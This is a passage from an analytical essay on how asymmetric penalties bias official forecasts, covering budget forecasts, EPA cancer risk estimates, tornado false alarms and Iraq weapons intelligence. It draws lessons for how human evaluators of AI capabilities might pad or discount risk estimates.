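The National Audit Office, which audits the government's accounts, examined the key assumptions behind the forecasts. Kelly explained in another answer in Hansard (2003) that the Treasury invited the office to audit any changes to these assumptions. The auditors also reviewed each assumption after three years to check whether it had produced "reasonable and cautious" projections and was still fit for use. They concluded that the growth assumption met this standard.

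The audits made it harder to include a hopeful assumption unnoticed, but they did not test for calibration. An auditor checking for caution would have had to object to the Treasury's neutral view of growth, even if it was the most accurate figure available. The auditors also checked selected assumptions rather than the whole forecast.

In data collected by Mühleisen and colleagues, Britain's budget balance was better than forecast by about 0.5% of GDP on average over the six years from 1997. The typical error was much larger, about 1.3% of GDP, so the average could have been luck. In the years that followed, borrowing repeatedly exceeded the Treasury's forecasts, even though the quarter-point margin was still in place. A cautious growth assumption could not guarantee a cautious budget forecast, because the Treasury could still be too optimistic about tax revenue or spending.

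### A separate office and a central forecast

In 2010 Britain's new Chancellor, George Osborne, argued that his predecessors had been too tempted to adjust forecasts to suit their budgets. He gave the job of forecasting to a new independent body, the Office for Budget Responsibility. It publishes central forecasts, which represent "the middle of a possible range of outcomes", and shows the uncertainty around them with scenarios and charts. The Chancellor can then separately decide how much room to leave between the forecast and the government's borrowing limits.

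The law requires the Office for Budget Responsibility to assess its own accuracy at least once a year. Its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026), published in June, covers the financial year 2024–25. The office forecast in March 2024 that the government would borrow £87 billion, but it borrowed £152 billion. The office's forecast from a year earlier was just as far off.

The old quarter-point margin would have made almost no difference to the £65 billion error. Over one year it would have lowered expected revenue by about £3 billion. One large error is also not good evidence of bias. The office has to assume that the government will stick to its stated policies, and about £26 billion of the error came from later decisions to spend more. Another £18 billion came from higher inflation and interest rates than expected. Outside forecasters made similar errors.

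The Office for Budget Responsibility found that it had consistently underestimated receipts from insurance premium tax, a minor tax on insurance policies, and it plans to review the economic data it uses to forecast them. It also found that it had overestimated, for a second year, how far departments would underspend their investment budgets.

In March 2022 the office assumed that the knock-on effects of higher energy prices would add another 25% to their direct effect on inflation. A later evaluation put the figure closer to 50%, and the office changed its assumption. The change was a bias correction rather than a precautionary margin, because it was based on evidence about past errors.

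The evaluation also shows why checking only the total is not enough. In July 2020, early in the Covid pandemic, the office published a central scenario in which borrowing would be £116 billion in 2024–25. That was £36 billion too low, a smaller error than in the forecasts made years later. But spending was £216 billion higher than in the scenario and revenue was £180 billion higher, so the two errors mostly cancelled out.

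### From budgets to AI evaluations

Canadian officials had to avoid one kind of error no matter what, but their official margin was too small to ensure that. An AI evaluator would face the same problem if her managers told her never to miss a dangerous capability but planned safeguards with little room for error. Asking her for an honest estimate might not help much unless the managers also relaxed the demand or declared a larger margin.

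Small adjustments by many people can add up in AI evaluation, as they did in Canada. One person chooses the threat scenario, another sets the pass mark, and others correct for weak elicitation, interpret the expert ratings and write the verdict. If five people each raise the odds of danger by a fifth to be safe, a probability of 10% becomes about 22%, even though no single adjustment looks like an exaggeration.

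Britain's experience shows the risk of relying on cautious inputs. In capability evaluations, for example, OpenAI's cautious treatment of refusals does not make up for weak elicitation. The dispute in Canada is also relevant to outside evaluators such as METR and SecureBio, who need access to a company's models and data to do more than repeat its conclusions.

Canada's forecasts of the budget balance were too low, and everyone in Ottawa knew that a deficit was a worse mistake than a surplus. AI evaluators face pressure in both directions, so Canada's experience is no reason to assume that their estimates are too high.

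Budget forecasts differ from forecasts of catastrophe mainly in how easily they can be checked against outcomes. A budget produces a result every year, in the same currency as the forecast, and even ten years of results left room for dispute about what caused the errors. Catastrophes are far rarer. Suppose an evaluator believes the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year but reports 3%. The probability of ten years without one is 90% if the annual chance is 1% and 74% if it is 3%, so an auditor would learn very little from such a decade about whether she had inflated her estimate. Forecasts of test scores, or of how much a model helps people in a controlled trial, are much closer to budget forecasts because the results arrive within months.

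## Working out a forecaster's penalties from past errors

Forecasters seldom state the penalties they are trying to avoid, but readers may be able to infer them from past errors. A forecaster who especially wants to avoid underestimates, for example, will overestimate more often. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Estimation and testing of forecast rationality under flexible loss*, developed a way to infer these penalties from a record of forecasts and outcomes, and other economists have since used it to study government forecasts.

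### From errors to penalties

The traditional test of a forecaster assumes that overestimates and underestimates cost her the same. If the penalty grows with the square of the error, her errors should average zero, and nothing she knew when she made a forecast should help to predict its error. Elliott and colleagues left the balance of penalties open. Their method has four steps:

1. Assume that the forecaster is rational, meaning that she uses what she knows to minimise her expected penalty.
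2. Write a loss function with an unknown asymmetry parameter, α. If e is the outcome minus the forecast, an underestimate costs α|e|ᵖ and an overestimate costs (1 − α)|e|ᵖ. The researcher chooses p, which is 1 for straight-line penalties and 2 for squared ones. The penalty ratio is α/(1 − α), so an α of 0.5 means equal penalties.
3. Find the value of α that makes her errors look most like those of a rational forecaster.
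4. Test whether even that value fits the record. If it doesn't, either she was not rational or her penalties had a different shape.

Under straight-line penalties, a rational forecaster reports the quantile α that matches her penalties, so the outcome should fall below her forecast with probability α. Without any other information, the estimate of α is the share of past outcomes that fell below her forecasts.

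Suppose an evaluator has made 20 estimates of how well models would do on a later, more thorough test, and 16 of the results were below her estimates. Then α is 16/20 = 0.8, and the penalty ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1. She behaved as if underestimating a model by a point were four times as bad as overestimating it by a point.

A rough 95% range for α is

0.8 ± 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/20),

which runs from 0.63 to 0.98. The penalty ratio could therefore be anything from under 2 to 1 to about 39 to 1. This formula is crude for so few cases, but a better one for small samples (Wilson's) still gives a range from 1.4 to 1 to about 11 to 1. If 160 of 200 results had come in below her estimates, the rough formula would narrow the range to between about 3 to 1 and 6 to 1.

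A different problem arises when every error falls on the same side. Canada's budget balance beat its forecast in all ten years that O'Neill examined. Taken literally, this means that overestimates were infinitely worse than underestimates to the forecaster. But a balance with a 26% chance of falling short each year would still beat its forecast ten times in a row about one time in twenty.

The estimated penalty ratio also depends on the assumed shape of the penalties. Suppose the evaluator's 16 overestimates averaged 5 points and her 4 underestimates averaged 10. Under squared penalties, the estimate of α is the total size of the overestimates divided by the total size of all the errors, which is 80/120, or 0.67. The same record then gives a penalty ratio of 2:1 instead of 4:1.

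### Testing whether any penalty fits

If the share of overestimates is the only fact available, some value of α will always fit it perfectly. The fourth step therefore also needs something the forecaster knew when she made each forecast, such as her previous error or how much testing she had done.

A rational evaluator with straight-line penalties and an α of 0.8 should overestimate 80% of the time, after both long and brief tests. She adds a larger margin after a brief test because she is less certain, but she always reports her 80th percentile. If an evaluator instead adds 8 points to every estimate and her beliefs follow a normal distribution, she will overestimate 79% of the time when her standard deviation is 10 points and 95% of the time when it is 5. No single α fits both figures, so with enough data the test would reject the hypothesis that she is rational with straight-line penalties.

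Twenty estimates are too few to show reliably whether a forecaster underestimates more often after brief tests. If half the estimates followed long tests and half followed brief ones, four underestimates might all come after brief tests, but chance alone would put all four in the same half about 9% of the time. With 40 estimates, split the same way, and eight underestimates, the chance of all eight falling in the same half is only about 0.3%.

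### What budget forecasters seem to fear

Elliott and colleagues applied their method to IMF and OECD forecasts of the G7 countries' budget deficits. They found that allowing for unequal penalties could change whether the forecasts were judged rational, which fits Zellner's argument that a biased forecast can be rational.

In *Government Forecasts of Budget Balances Under Asymmetric Loss*, Rülke and Pierdzioch (2014) studied 15 European governments and found that the penalties varied by country. The penalties were more lopsided when governments forecast further ahead and when a parliamentary election was approaching, but the government's ideology made no difference. Governments under a fiscal rule, such as a limit on deficits, acted as if overpredicting the budget balance was worse than underpredicting it by the same amount, as Canada's officials had done.

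The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) forecasts the US economy for the president, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) forecasts it for Congress. In *How to Forecast the American Budget*, a former head of CBO told Statecraft that for people at the White House or OMB, "your only objective is implementing the president's agenda". High growth forecasts help with that because they make tax cuts and new spending look affordable.

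In *Forecast bias of government agencies*, Krol used Elliott and colleagues' method to compare the two offices' forecasts of economic growth. OMB's forecasts were too high, by 5% two years ahead and 14% five years ahead. CBO's were too low, and so was the Blue Chip consensus, an average of private forecasts. Krol argues that this is consistent with the offices' different incentives.

The size and even the direction of these errors depend on the years in the sample. Cashell (2006), in *Long-Term Economic Growth and Budget Projections*, examined forecasts from 1985 onwards and found that OMB, CBO and the Blue Chip consensus had all been too pessimistic on average. OMB had the smallest average error because it was the most optimistic of the three. CBO's *Economic Forecasting Record* (2023) reports that the agency's average error for growth is close to zero, but that its forecasts of interest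 rates and wage growth are too high on average. Fear of understating the deficit could explain the high interest rate forecasts, since higher rates make debt more expensive, but not the high wage forecasts, since higher wages bring in more tax.

The gap between the two offices' forecasts is easier to establish than either office's bias, and it was wide in 2025. American Action Forum's *How CBO's Latest Economic Projections Compare to Other Forecasts* reports that OMB expected long-run growth of 2.9% a year, while CBO expected about 1.8%. After ten years, the economy would be 11% larger under OMB's forecast than under CBO's. Econbrowser's *CBO, CEA-OMB-Treasury, and SPF GDP Forecasts* shows that the administration's forecast for later years was also well above the median in a survey of professional forecasters.

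American states tend to underestimate revenue in their forecasts. Most have some legal duty to balance their budgets, so a shortfall forces spending cuts or tax rises, while a surplus is welcome. *Consistent underestimation bias, the asymmetrical loss function, and homogeneous sources of bias* (2006) confirms this tendency and attributes it to forecasters losing less from an underestimate than from an overestimate. It also suggests that some of the bias may come from errors in the economic predictions that many states take from the same national firms.

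Businesses and central banks also seem to treat errors in one direction as worse than errors in the other. *Mincer–Zarnowitz quantile and expectile regressions for forecast evaluations under asymmetric loss functions* uses a related method to estimate that a computer manufacturer treated forecasts that were too low as about four times as bad as forecasts that were too high. It also estimates that the US Federal Reserve treated overpredicting economic growth as about 1.5 times as bad as underpredicting it.

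### Forecasts that stay below a limit

The European Union's Stability and Growth Pact limits budget deficits to 3% of GDP. A country that exceeds the limit, or seems about to, can face a formal procedure to correct its deficit. Only countries that use the euro can be fined for failing to comply, and the EU has never imposed a fine, so the main consequence has been political embarrassment.

Frankel and Schreger (2012), in *Over-optimistic Official Forecasts in the Eurozone and Fiscal Rules*, counted how often governments forecast a deficit above 3% between 1999 and 2007, and how often they ended up with one:

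| Countries and horizon | Number of forecasts | Forecast breaches | Actual breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro, one year ahead | 94 | 8 | 30 |
| Euro, two years ahead | 82 | 1 | 28 |
| Euro, three years ahead | 70 | 0 | 24 |
| Non-euro, one year ahead | 115 | 5 | 8 |
| Non-euro, two years ahead | 93 | 5 | 8 |
| Non-euro, three years ahead | 53 | 2 | 10 |

Euro governments forecasting two years ahead predicted one breach of the 3% deficit limit and had 28. Honest forecasters could have produced similar counts, because a single deficit forecast doesn't include the probability of a breach. Breaches happened 34% of the time. If every government had put its chance of a breach at 34%, its median forecast would still have been below 3% every time.

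*Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* (Frankel and Schreger, 2016) compares official forecasts with those of private forecasters, who had no reason to care whether their numbers fell above or below the 3% deficit limit. The official forecasts for euro countries stopped abruptly at the limit, but the private forecasts for the same countries continued past it, as did the actual deficits. When private forecasters predicted breaches that governments did not, they were usually right.

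Euro governments were also most optimistic when they had most to gain from it. Frankel and Schreger (2012) found that those with deficits below 3% of GDP were no more optimistic than other governments. Those already above 3% overestimated the next year's budget balance by 1.6% of GDP more than non-euro governments in the same position. For forecasts two years ahead, the difference was about 2% of GDP, though the evidence for that figure is weaker.

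Greece was the most extreme case. In 2000 its government forecast a deficit below 2% of GDP within a year and a surplus within three years. The deficits that followed were 4% to 5%. The government then forecast steady improvement from this worse position, and it did the same every year for the next decade.

The bias also appeared in forecasts by the European Commission, which helps to enforce the limit and relies partly on information from national officials. Gilbert and de Jong (2014), in *Does the Stability and Growth Pact induce a bias*, used data available at the time to reconstruct whether each government expected its deficit to exceed 3%. When a euro government expected this, the Commission's forecast of its budget balance was too optimistic by about 1.3% of GDP. The researchers could not establish this bias for countries outside the euro.

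The euro results may differ from those of Rülke and Pierdzioch, who found that fiscal rules increased the penalty for overpredicting the balance, because governments got into trouble at different points. Canadian ministers faced blame if a deficit occurred, so their officials' forecasts were too pessimistic. A euro government could get into trouble as soon as it forecast a breach but could blame an actual breach on events, so its forecasts were too optimistic. National rules may have restored some of the penalty for missing a forecast. Frankel and Schreger found less optimism in euro countries that had strong budget rules of their own. Cronin and McInerney (2024), in *Institutional Quality and Official Budgetary Forecast Performance in EU Member States*, also found that national budget frameworks offset undue optimism in 24 countries between 2008 and 2019. However, countries that value honest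 forecasts may be more likely to adopt such rules, so the rules may not fully explain the lower optimism.

In all these cases, the direction of the bias follows the incentive rather than general caution. When a threshold has consequences, estimates gather on its safe side, which for a government is the side that avoids trouble, even if it is not the prudent one. The same could happen with capability thresholds. Suppose a company had to delay a release whenever its evaluators put the probability of a dangerous capability at 20% or more. Many estimates between 15% and 19%, with hardly any between 20% and 24%, would be suspicious. If the company instead blamed evaluators only for missing dangerous capabilities, the estimates might gather just above 20%.

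### Padding, incompetence or surprise

The main objection to inferring penalties from errors is that different causes can produce the same errors. An evaluator may overestimate 16 models out of 20 because she fears missing a danger, because she overcorrected for weak elicitation, or because models improved less than anyone expected during that period. The estimate of α is 0.8 in each case.

The statistical test can rule out some kinds of incompetence. If an evaluator's errors are predictable from things she knew, such as her previous errors, there may be no value of α that fits them, and the test will then reject the hypothesis that she used her information efficiently. Krol found that OMB and CBO seemed to waste available information when he assumed equal penalties, but to use it efficiently when he allowed for unequal ones. This is evidence against carelessness that leaves predictable errors,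 but not against a stable mistake. An evaluator who always overcorrects for weak elicitation to the same degree can pass the test as easily as one who pads her estimates on purpose.

Forecasters also pass the test more easily when the researcher lets the penalties vary. The more flexible test includes equal penalties as an option, so its best-fitting α will match the record at least as well as equal penalties do. Some of the improvement Rülke and Pierdzioch found when they allowed for asymmetry would therefore appear even if governments had equal penalties. Passing is even weaker evidence when the records are short.

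The result can also depend on how researchers measure the errors. Chatagny and Siliverstovs (2013) applied the method to tax forecasts from the 26 Swiss cantons between 1944 and 2010, and found unequal penalties in most cantons when they measured the errors in per cent. A researcher who tests forecasts of changes rather than levels may reach a different conclusion about the same forecaster. For example, an evaluator who overestimates every model by 10 points is still right about how much each one improves on the last.

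Surprises are a serious problem because they affect many forecasts at once, so one recession can make a whole continent's budgets look dishonest. Comparing official forecasts with private ones made at about the same time largely avoids this, since neither group knew what was coming. In the 2016 study by Frankel and Schreger, official one-year forecasts of the budget balance were too high by 0.34% of GDP on average, but the standard error was also 0.34, so the result could easily have been luck. The same forecasts were 0.26% of GDP above the private ones, with a standard error of 0.08, which makes luck a poor explanation for that gap.

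The gap does not show that officials meant to mislead anyone. Frankel and Schreger allow that governments may have been thinking wishfully rather than gaming the rules. The abrupt stop at 3% makes gaming more plausible, because we would not expect general optimism to stop at a legal limit. But governments also present these forecasts as plans, and a minister may sincerely intend to get below 3% and then fail.

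Incentives that look alike do not always lead to the same bias. *Manipulating Fiscal Forecasts* (2017), which covers German state governments from 1980 to 2014, finds no sign that elections influenced forecasts in the west. In the east, governments underestimated tax revenue before elections by about 0.36% of GDP and spending by about 0.20%, which made government look smaller than it turned out to be.

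Finland shows why a comparison group is useful. Kangasrääsiö (2024), in *Ex-post evaluation of the official short-term fiscal forecasts*, examined forecasts made between 1997 and 2021. Outside the crisis years of 2009 and 2020, the finance ministry's year-ahead forecasts of the budget balance were too pessimistic. The central bank, a private research institute, the OECD and the European Commission were too pessimistic as well, and the ministry was no more biased than they were, so its pessimism may not have been a safety margin. The others may have copied the ministry's caution, as private forecasters may have done in Canada, or all of them may have made the same honest mistake.

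A forecaster who usually looks too pessimistic may not have made a mistake. If a crisis strikes in 2 years out of 25 and worsens the budget balance by 6% of GDP, a calibrated mean forecast should be about 0.5% of GDP below the result of a normal year. The forecaster will then look too pessimistic in every year without a crisis.

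## What padded estimates do to later decisions

If an executive knows exactly how much an evaluator pads her estimates, the padding need not harm his decision. This is the best argument for leaving padding alone, and it is correct for a single yes/no decision.

### One decision and a known amount of padding

Suppose the executive can spend $1 million on safeguards that would prevent an attack costing $20 million. He should buy them if the probability of the attack is above 5%, because 5% of $20 million is $1 million. His decision threshold, t, is therefore 5%.

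An evaluator who gives misses a weight of w multiplies the odds of danger by w before she reports them. If the executive compares her report with his threshold, he acts whenever her real belief is above

t/(t + w(1 − t)).

With t = 5% and w = 9, this is 0.05/(0.05 + 9 × 0.95), or 0.58%. He would have bought the same safeguards for the same models if she had reported what she believed and he had used a threshold of 0.58%. If that seems too cautious to him, he can let her keep padding and raise his threshold for her reports to 32%, which is what she reports when she believes 5%.

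Padding could even improve the decision. A threshold of 0.58% would be right for an attack that cost $172 million. If the company would bear $20 million of that and the public the rest, an executive who considered only the company's losses would set the threshold too high, and the evaluator's padding would offset the error.

Many analysts seem to reason this way. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, risk analysts feel responsible for safety and think a false assurance is far worse than a false alarm. Talbot Page argued in 1978 that society should respond to uncertain environmental risks by balancing the costs of the two errors. His argument is a good reason to choose a low threshold, but it does not require changing the estimate.

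But the executive may already have included the public's losses when he chose 5%. If so, the padding counts them twice, and he buys safeguards that cost more than the harm they can be expected to prevent. He can avoid this only if he knows w, which evaluators rarely state. Most estimates also feed into larger calculations, comparisons between risks and later assessments, where nobody can undo the padding by moving one threshold.

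### Small margins multiply

Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986), in *The Perils of Prudence*, examined how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated the risk of cancer from pollution. The agency looked for a "plausible upper bound" rather than a best estimate, and its analysts made cautious assumptions at every stage:

- When they estimated emissions, they often assumed that factories ran at full capacity, though few did. They also assumed that new dyes would stay in use for 40 years, more than three times the real average.
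- When they estimated the highest individual exposure, they imagined someone who spent a whole life at the most polluted spot and never went indoors.
- When they estimated the cancer risk from a given dose, they used the most sensitive strain of animal and counted benign tumours as well as malignant ones. They also converted doses from animals to people by surface area rather than weight, which made the risk about 13 times higher for mouse data.

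An analyst could defend most of these assumptions one at a time, but their effects multiply. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and the analyst doubles the expected value of each, the estimate will be 2⁵ = 32 times the expected risk.

The range of defensible answers can be far wider than that. Experts who studied perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, considered just two values for each of three factors. Their highest risk estimate was 35,000 times their lowest, so each factor changed the estimate about 33-fold on average. Nobody knew which combination of values was closest to the truth, but the EPA's standard procedure would have been to use the one that gave the highest estimate.

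The officials who wrote the rules usually received only the upper bound. Nichols and Zeckhauser thought that most of them knew it was an upper bound, but that far fewer realised how many upward adjustments it included.

Multiplying upper percentiles has a similar effect. Suppose an analyst is uncertain about five independent factors, and her 95th percentile for each is twice her median. If the logarithm of each factor follows a normal distribution, the true 95th percentile of the product is about 4.7 times its median. Multiplying the five separate 95th percentiles gives 32 times the median. The product has only about one chance in 8,500 of exceeding that figure, so a 95% safety margin at each step produces an overall margin of about 99.99%.

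Estimates of harm from AI have the same structure. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate the yearly damage from a type of cyberattack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. In this invented example, somebody raises each factor by half to be safe:

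| Factor | Honest estimate | Padded estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 20 | 30 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 15 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 7.5% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| Expected damage per year | $10 million | $50.6 million |

An attack has several steps, such as getting into a network and running malicious code there, so its chance of success is itself a product of the chances at each step. If an attack has five steps and the attacker has a 50% chance at each, given success so far, the attack succeeds 3.1% of the time. An evaluator who pads each step to 70% will put the chance at 16.8%, 5.4 times as high. If she also raises the other three factors by half, she will overstate the yearly damage 18-fold.

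Murray and colleagues avoid multiplying worst cases. For one of their nine scenarios, nine cybersecurity experts gave a central estimate and a range for each factor. A computer then drew a value from each range, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. A draw with a very high number of attackers usually has ordinary values for the other factors, so extreme combinations are as rare in the results as they should be. But the method would not help if the experts padded their ranges. The researchers also advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

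### Attention goes to the wrong risks

If analysts exaggerate some risks more than others, their estimates can put the risks in the wrong order. In an example from Nichols and Zeckhauser, substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but analysts overstate A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10. If the true risks are 20 and 10 deaths a year, the estimates are 40 and 100.

Suppose a regulator can halve only one of these risks. He will choose B, expecting to save 50 lives, but will save only 5. He could have saved 10 by choosing A. If the two substances are rival pesticides, the padding would increase the number of deaths, because farmers who can no longer buy B will use more of A.

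Padding exaggerates the most uncertain risks the most. In the 1980s, people considered two estimates of the lives that air bags would save far apart if they differed by a factor of two, because analysts could count road deaths. Estimates for carcinogens routinely differed by a factor of 100 or more, which gave analysts much more room to choose a cautious figure. The theory of asymmetric loss predicts the same pattern. An AI company that divided its safety budget according to padded estimates would tend to overspend on the dangers it had tested least. Uncertainty about a danger is a good reason to fund more tests, but doesn't by itself justify more safeguards.

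In 1985, for example, the EPA decided to reduce the lead allowed in petrol. It expected 150,000 fewer children to have potentially hazardous levels of lead in their blood, and thought the rule might prevent 5,000 deaths a year from heart disease and strokes among middle-aged men. Critics objected that refiners would replace the lead with more benzene, which causes cancer.

The agency had estimated the two risks very differently. For benzene, it started from workers who had breathed several hundred parts per million, assumed that risk falls in proportion to dose, and applied the result to the whole population at concentrations more than 1,000 times lower. For lead, it counted only harms that researchers had documented at or near current exposures. Because the best data on heart disease came from white men aged 40 to 59, its estimate for adults covered only that group.

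In this case the mismatch did no damage. Even the cautious method predicted fewer than four cancers a year from benzene at petrol stations. Further analysis also suggested that the rule would reduce benzene emissions, because leaded petrol was ruining the catalytic converters that cleaned exhaust gases. The example shows how easily agencies can compare a padded number with an unpadded one, but it doesn't show that they often make the wrong choice as a result. Nichols and Zeckhauser call it an open question whether cautious estimates raise or lower the total risk to the public.

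#### The expected-value alternative

Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted scientists to report the possible risks with a probability for each, and regulators to use the mean. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a chemical gives cancer to 1 person in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it gives cancer to 10 in 100,000. The mean risk is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 per 100,000, which is about a fifth of the upper bound but nearly twice the most likely value.

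Using the upper bound can be the more dangerous choice. In another of their examples, chemical A certainly causes cancer in 1 of every 10,000 people exposed each year. Chemical B has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of causing cancer in 1 of every 1,000. For 100,000 people, that means 10 cancers a year from A and an expected 5 from B. A regulator who compared upper bounds would think B ten times as dangerous as A. If he banned B and everyone used A instead, he would double the expected number of cancers.

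Some people would still choose A, because B might cause 100 cancers in a year and A never would. Nichols and Zeckhauser doubted that a thousand deaths in one accident are worse than a thousand separate deaths. They added that the question hardly matters for most carcinogens, whose victims are few and scattered. It matters more for AI, where the main fear is a single catastrophe that a society might not recover from.

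*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes the opposite view from theirs on what to aim for. It argues that researchers must bound the worst outcomes because average performance can hide rare, severe failures, and it points out that nuclear regulators do not judge safety by expected outcomes. But it also notes that these regulators measure the remaining risk with explicit uncertainty analysis instead of single numbers. Someone who cares most about the worst case needs to know how bad and how likely it is, and a padded estimate gives neither.

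### Readers who discount

People who suspect padding may correct for it. Nichols and Zeckhauser expected regulators to do this once they noticed that analysts always "cry wolf". They feared that regulators would then base their decisions more on what was affordable or politically convenient.

The executive with the 5% threshold can make two kinds of mistake if he does not know whether the evaluator pads. In the table, an evaluator who pads uses w = 9, and a reader who discounts divides the reported odds by 9.

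| Evaluator's belief | Does she pad? | Report | Does he discount? | What he concludes | What he does | Right decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Yes | 8.3% | No | 8.3% | Buys safeguards | No |
| 1% | Yes | 8.3% | Yes | 1% | Nothing | Yes |
| 10% | No | 10% | No | 10% | Buys safeguards | Yes |
| 10% | No | 10% | Yes | 1.2% | Nothing | No |

In the first case he spends $1 million to avoid an expected loss of $200,000, so he wastes $800,000. In the last case he saves $1 million but accepts an expected loss of $2 million, which leaves him $1 million worse off. Padding can therefore lead to the error it was supposed to prevent. It may also harm a different evaluator, who reported her honest belief to a reader who had learned to distrust such numbers.

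An evaluator who expects readers to discount her estimates also has a reason to pad them more. If she believes the probability is 10% and knows that the executive will divide her odds by 9, she has to report 50% for him to arrive at 10%. This makes honest reporting harder even if she has no wish to exaggerate.

#### Evidence from tornado warnings

Researchers who study how strongly people discount warnings have looked most closely at tornadoes in the United States, where about three-quarters of official warnings are false alarms.

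Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared areas that differed in the share of warnings that were false alarms from 1986 onwards, controlling for factors such as tornado strength and the length of advance warning. They estimated that a tornado would kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more where this share was one standard deviation higher. They did not observe whether anyone had ignored a warning, so something else about these areas might explain the difference.

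In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked residents of counties with tornado warnings what they had done, interviewing them within a month of the event. People were less likely to take shelter in counties with more false alarms, but they did not seem to know how common false alarms were. Nearly 65% rated the frequency at 1 or 2 on a scale of 1 to 10, though more than half of warnings were false alarms in most areas. The actual false alarm rate did not predict people's ratings once the researchers controlled for other factors, and the ratings did not predict whether people took shelter. This makes it hard to explain the result as people deliberately discounting warnings, and Trainor and colleagues urged "significant caution" in interpreting it.

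A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect in four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern states. The actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people had taken protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act. However, the average share of false alarms was about 87%, and about 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning had been false. Because warnings were usually right in so few places, the study could have missed an effect that appears when the share of false alarms is between, say, 40% and 80%.

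Earlier research on hurricanes and floods mostly found no false-alarm effect either, and in an experiment with winter weather warnings, fewer false alarms did not significantly improve compliance. Lim and colleagues cite research in which missed tornadoes, as well as false alarms, reduced people's trust in the National Weather Service. Frequent false alarms may make people respond less, but these studies do not establish how large the effect is or that it always occurs.

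*False alarms and near misses* (2023), a briefing by the UCL Warning Research Centre, states more confidently that frequent false alarms weaken the response over time. It adds that agencies can limit scepticism by being open with the public. This matches the views of many of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed, who distinguished between a warning that was reasonable at the time and one that nobody should have issued.

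Unlike people deciding whether to shelter from a tornado, executives who read AI evaluations can question the evaluator, and acting on a warning requires more from them than a few minutes in a basement. They also get far less feedback. A family knows by evening that no tornado came, but an executive who installs safeguards because of an 8.3% estimate may never find out whether the model was dangerous. If he discounts estimates, it will probably be because he knows about the evaluator's incentives, or because he has heard many alarms and seen no catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is a poor reason to discount them, since the safeguards might have prevented one.

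### Worst-case estimates without their caveats

Readers can also err by forgetting that a number was cautious. British intelligence on Iraq in the 1990s is a well-documented case.

The Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for British ministers, had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the Gulf War of 1991. In 1990 it judged that Iraq, without much foreign help, was at least four years away from a nuclear weapon. International inspectors then discovered a much larger programme, and the committee concluded that Iraq could have built its first weapon by 1993 if there had been no war.

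For chemical weapons, the committee's analysts made a worst-case calculation. They estimated that Iraq's factories could produce a combined 3,000 to 5,000 tonnes a year and assumed that the factories had run at full capacity for two years, which gave a stockpile of 6,000 to 10,000 tonnes. Iraq later declared that it had produced 3,859 tonnes over the whole programme and had used most of it in its war with Iran. UN inspectors could not fully verify this.

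Giving a worst case to commanders about to send soldiers into battle was reasonable, and the committee at first stated its assumptions, but it stopped doing so after May 1991. The Butler Review, a 2004 official inquiry into the intelligence, concluded that the estimate, "shorn of its assumptions", may have become the "prevailing wisdom". The later Iraq Inquiry quotes this passage in *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*.

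Once the caveats were gone, people could use the estimate to test whether Iraq was telling the truth. Suppose Iraq had 1,000 tonnes left and declared all of it. An analyst who believed it had 10,000 tonnes would conclude that it was hiding 9,000, so an estimate padded for safety would become evidence of deception. Iraq had deceived the inspectors about other things, which made the conclusion easy to believe.

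The Butler Review saw the same risk in missile estimates. In April 1991 the committee thought that Iraq might have up to 600 left, "but probably less". In May it was "confident" that Iraq had substantially under-reported its missiles. By January 1992 it had reduced its estimate of hidden missiles to about 100.

The inquiry also found that past underestimates had influenced the analysts for longer than past overestimates, though both deserved equal attention. Organisations that learn mainly from their underestimates will gradually raise their estimates, even if nobody decides to pad them.

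The American, British and other forces that invaded Iraq in 2003 did not find significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons. The worst-case estimates were only one reason for the mistake. British intelligence had few sources with direct knowledge of the weapons, and several of their reports later proved unreliable. The inquiry found no evidence that anyone had deliberately distorted the assessments, which suggests that careful people can lose track of a safety margin.

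AI evaluators risk something similar because they often start from the verdict on the previous model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic kept the word "conservatively" when referring to its earlier verdicts, so readers could tell that those verdicts were precautions. If a later author had dropped the word, the verdicts would have looked like findings.

The effect can grow quickly. Suppose that a year after the evaluator who believed 10% reported 30%, a colleague assesses the next model. Her evidence suggests the odds have doubled, so the probability should be about 18%. But she starts from the published 30% and gets 46%. If she then pads the odds by the same factor as the first evaluator, she reports 77%. Readers will see a jump from 30% to 77% in one year, when honest reports would have shown a rise from 10% to 18%.

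### Are cautious estimates really too high?

Adam Finkel, a risk researcher at the think tank Resources for the Future, argued in *Has risk assessment become too conservative* (1989) that critics of caution had overstated their case. He said the EPA's estimates contained errors in both directions, and that its critics noticed only the ones that made risks look too large.

Analysts often left out routes of exposure. For example, people inhale chemicals that evaporate from hot water in the shower, and this can matter more than the routes that analysts count. The standard method also assumed that people vary as little as laboratory rats in their response to carcinogens, although some people are much more sensitive than others. A cautious assumption elsewhere in the calculation may only make up for such gaps.

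Finkel also defended some of the cautious steps. If 5 rats out of 50 develop tumours, the best guess for the risk is 10%. But if the true risk were 20%, five or fewer of the 50 would still develop tumours about 5% of the time. Using a figure above 10% allows for the possibility that the small sample understated the risk. He had less sympathy for worst-case assumptions about exposure that analysts could easily have checked against data.

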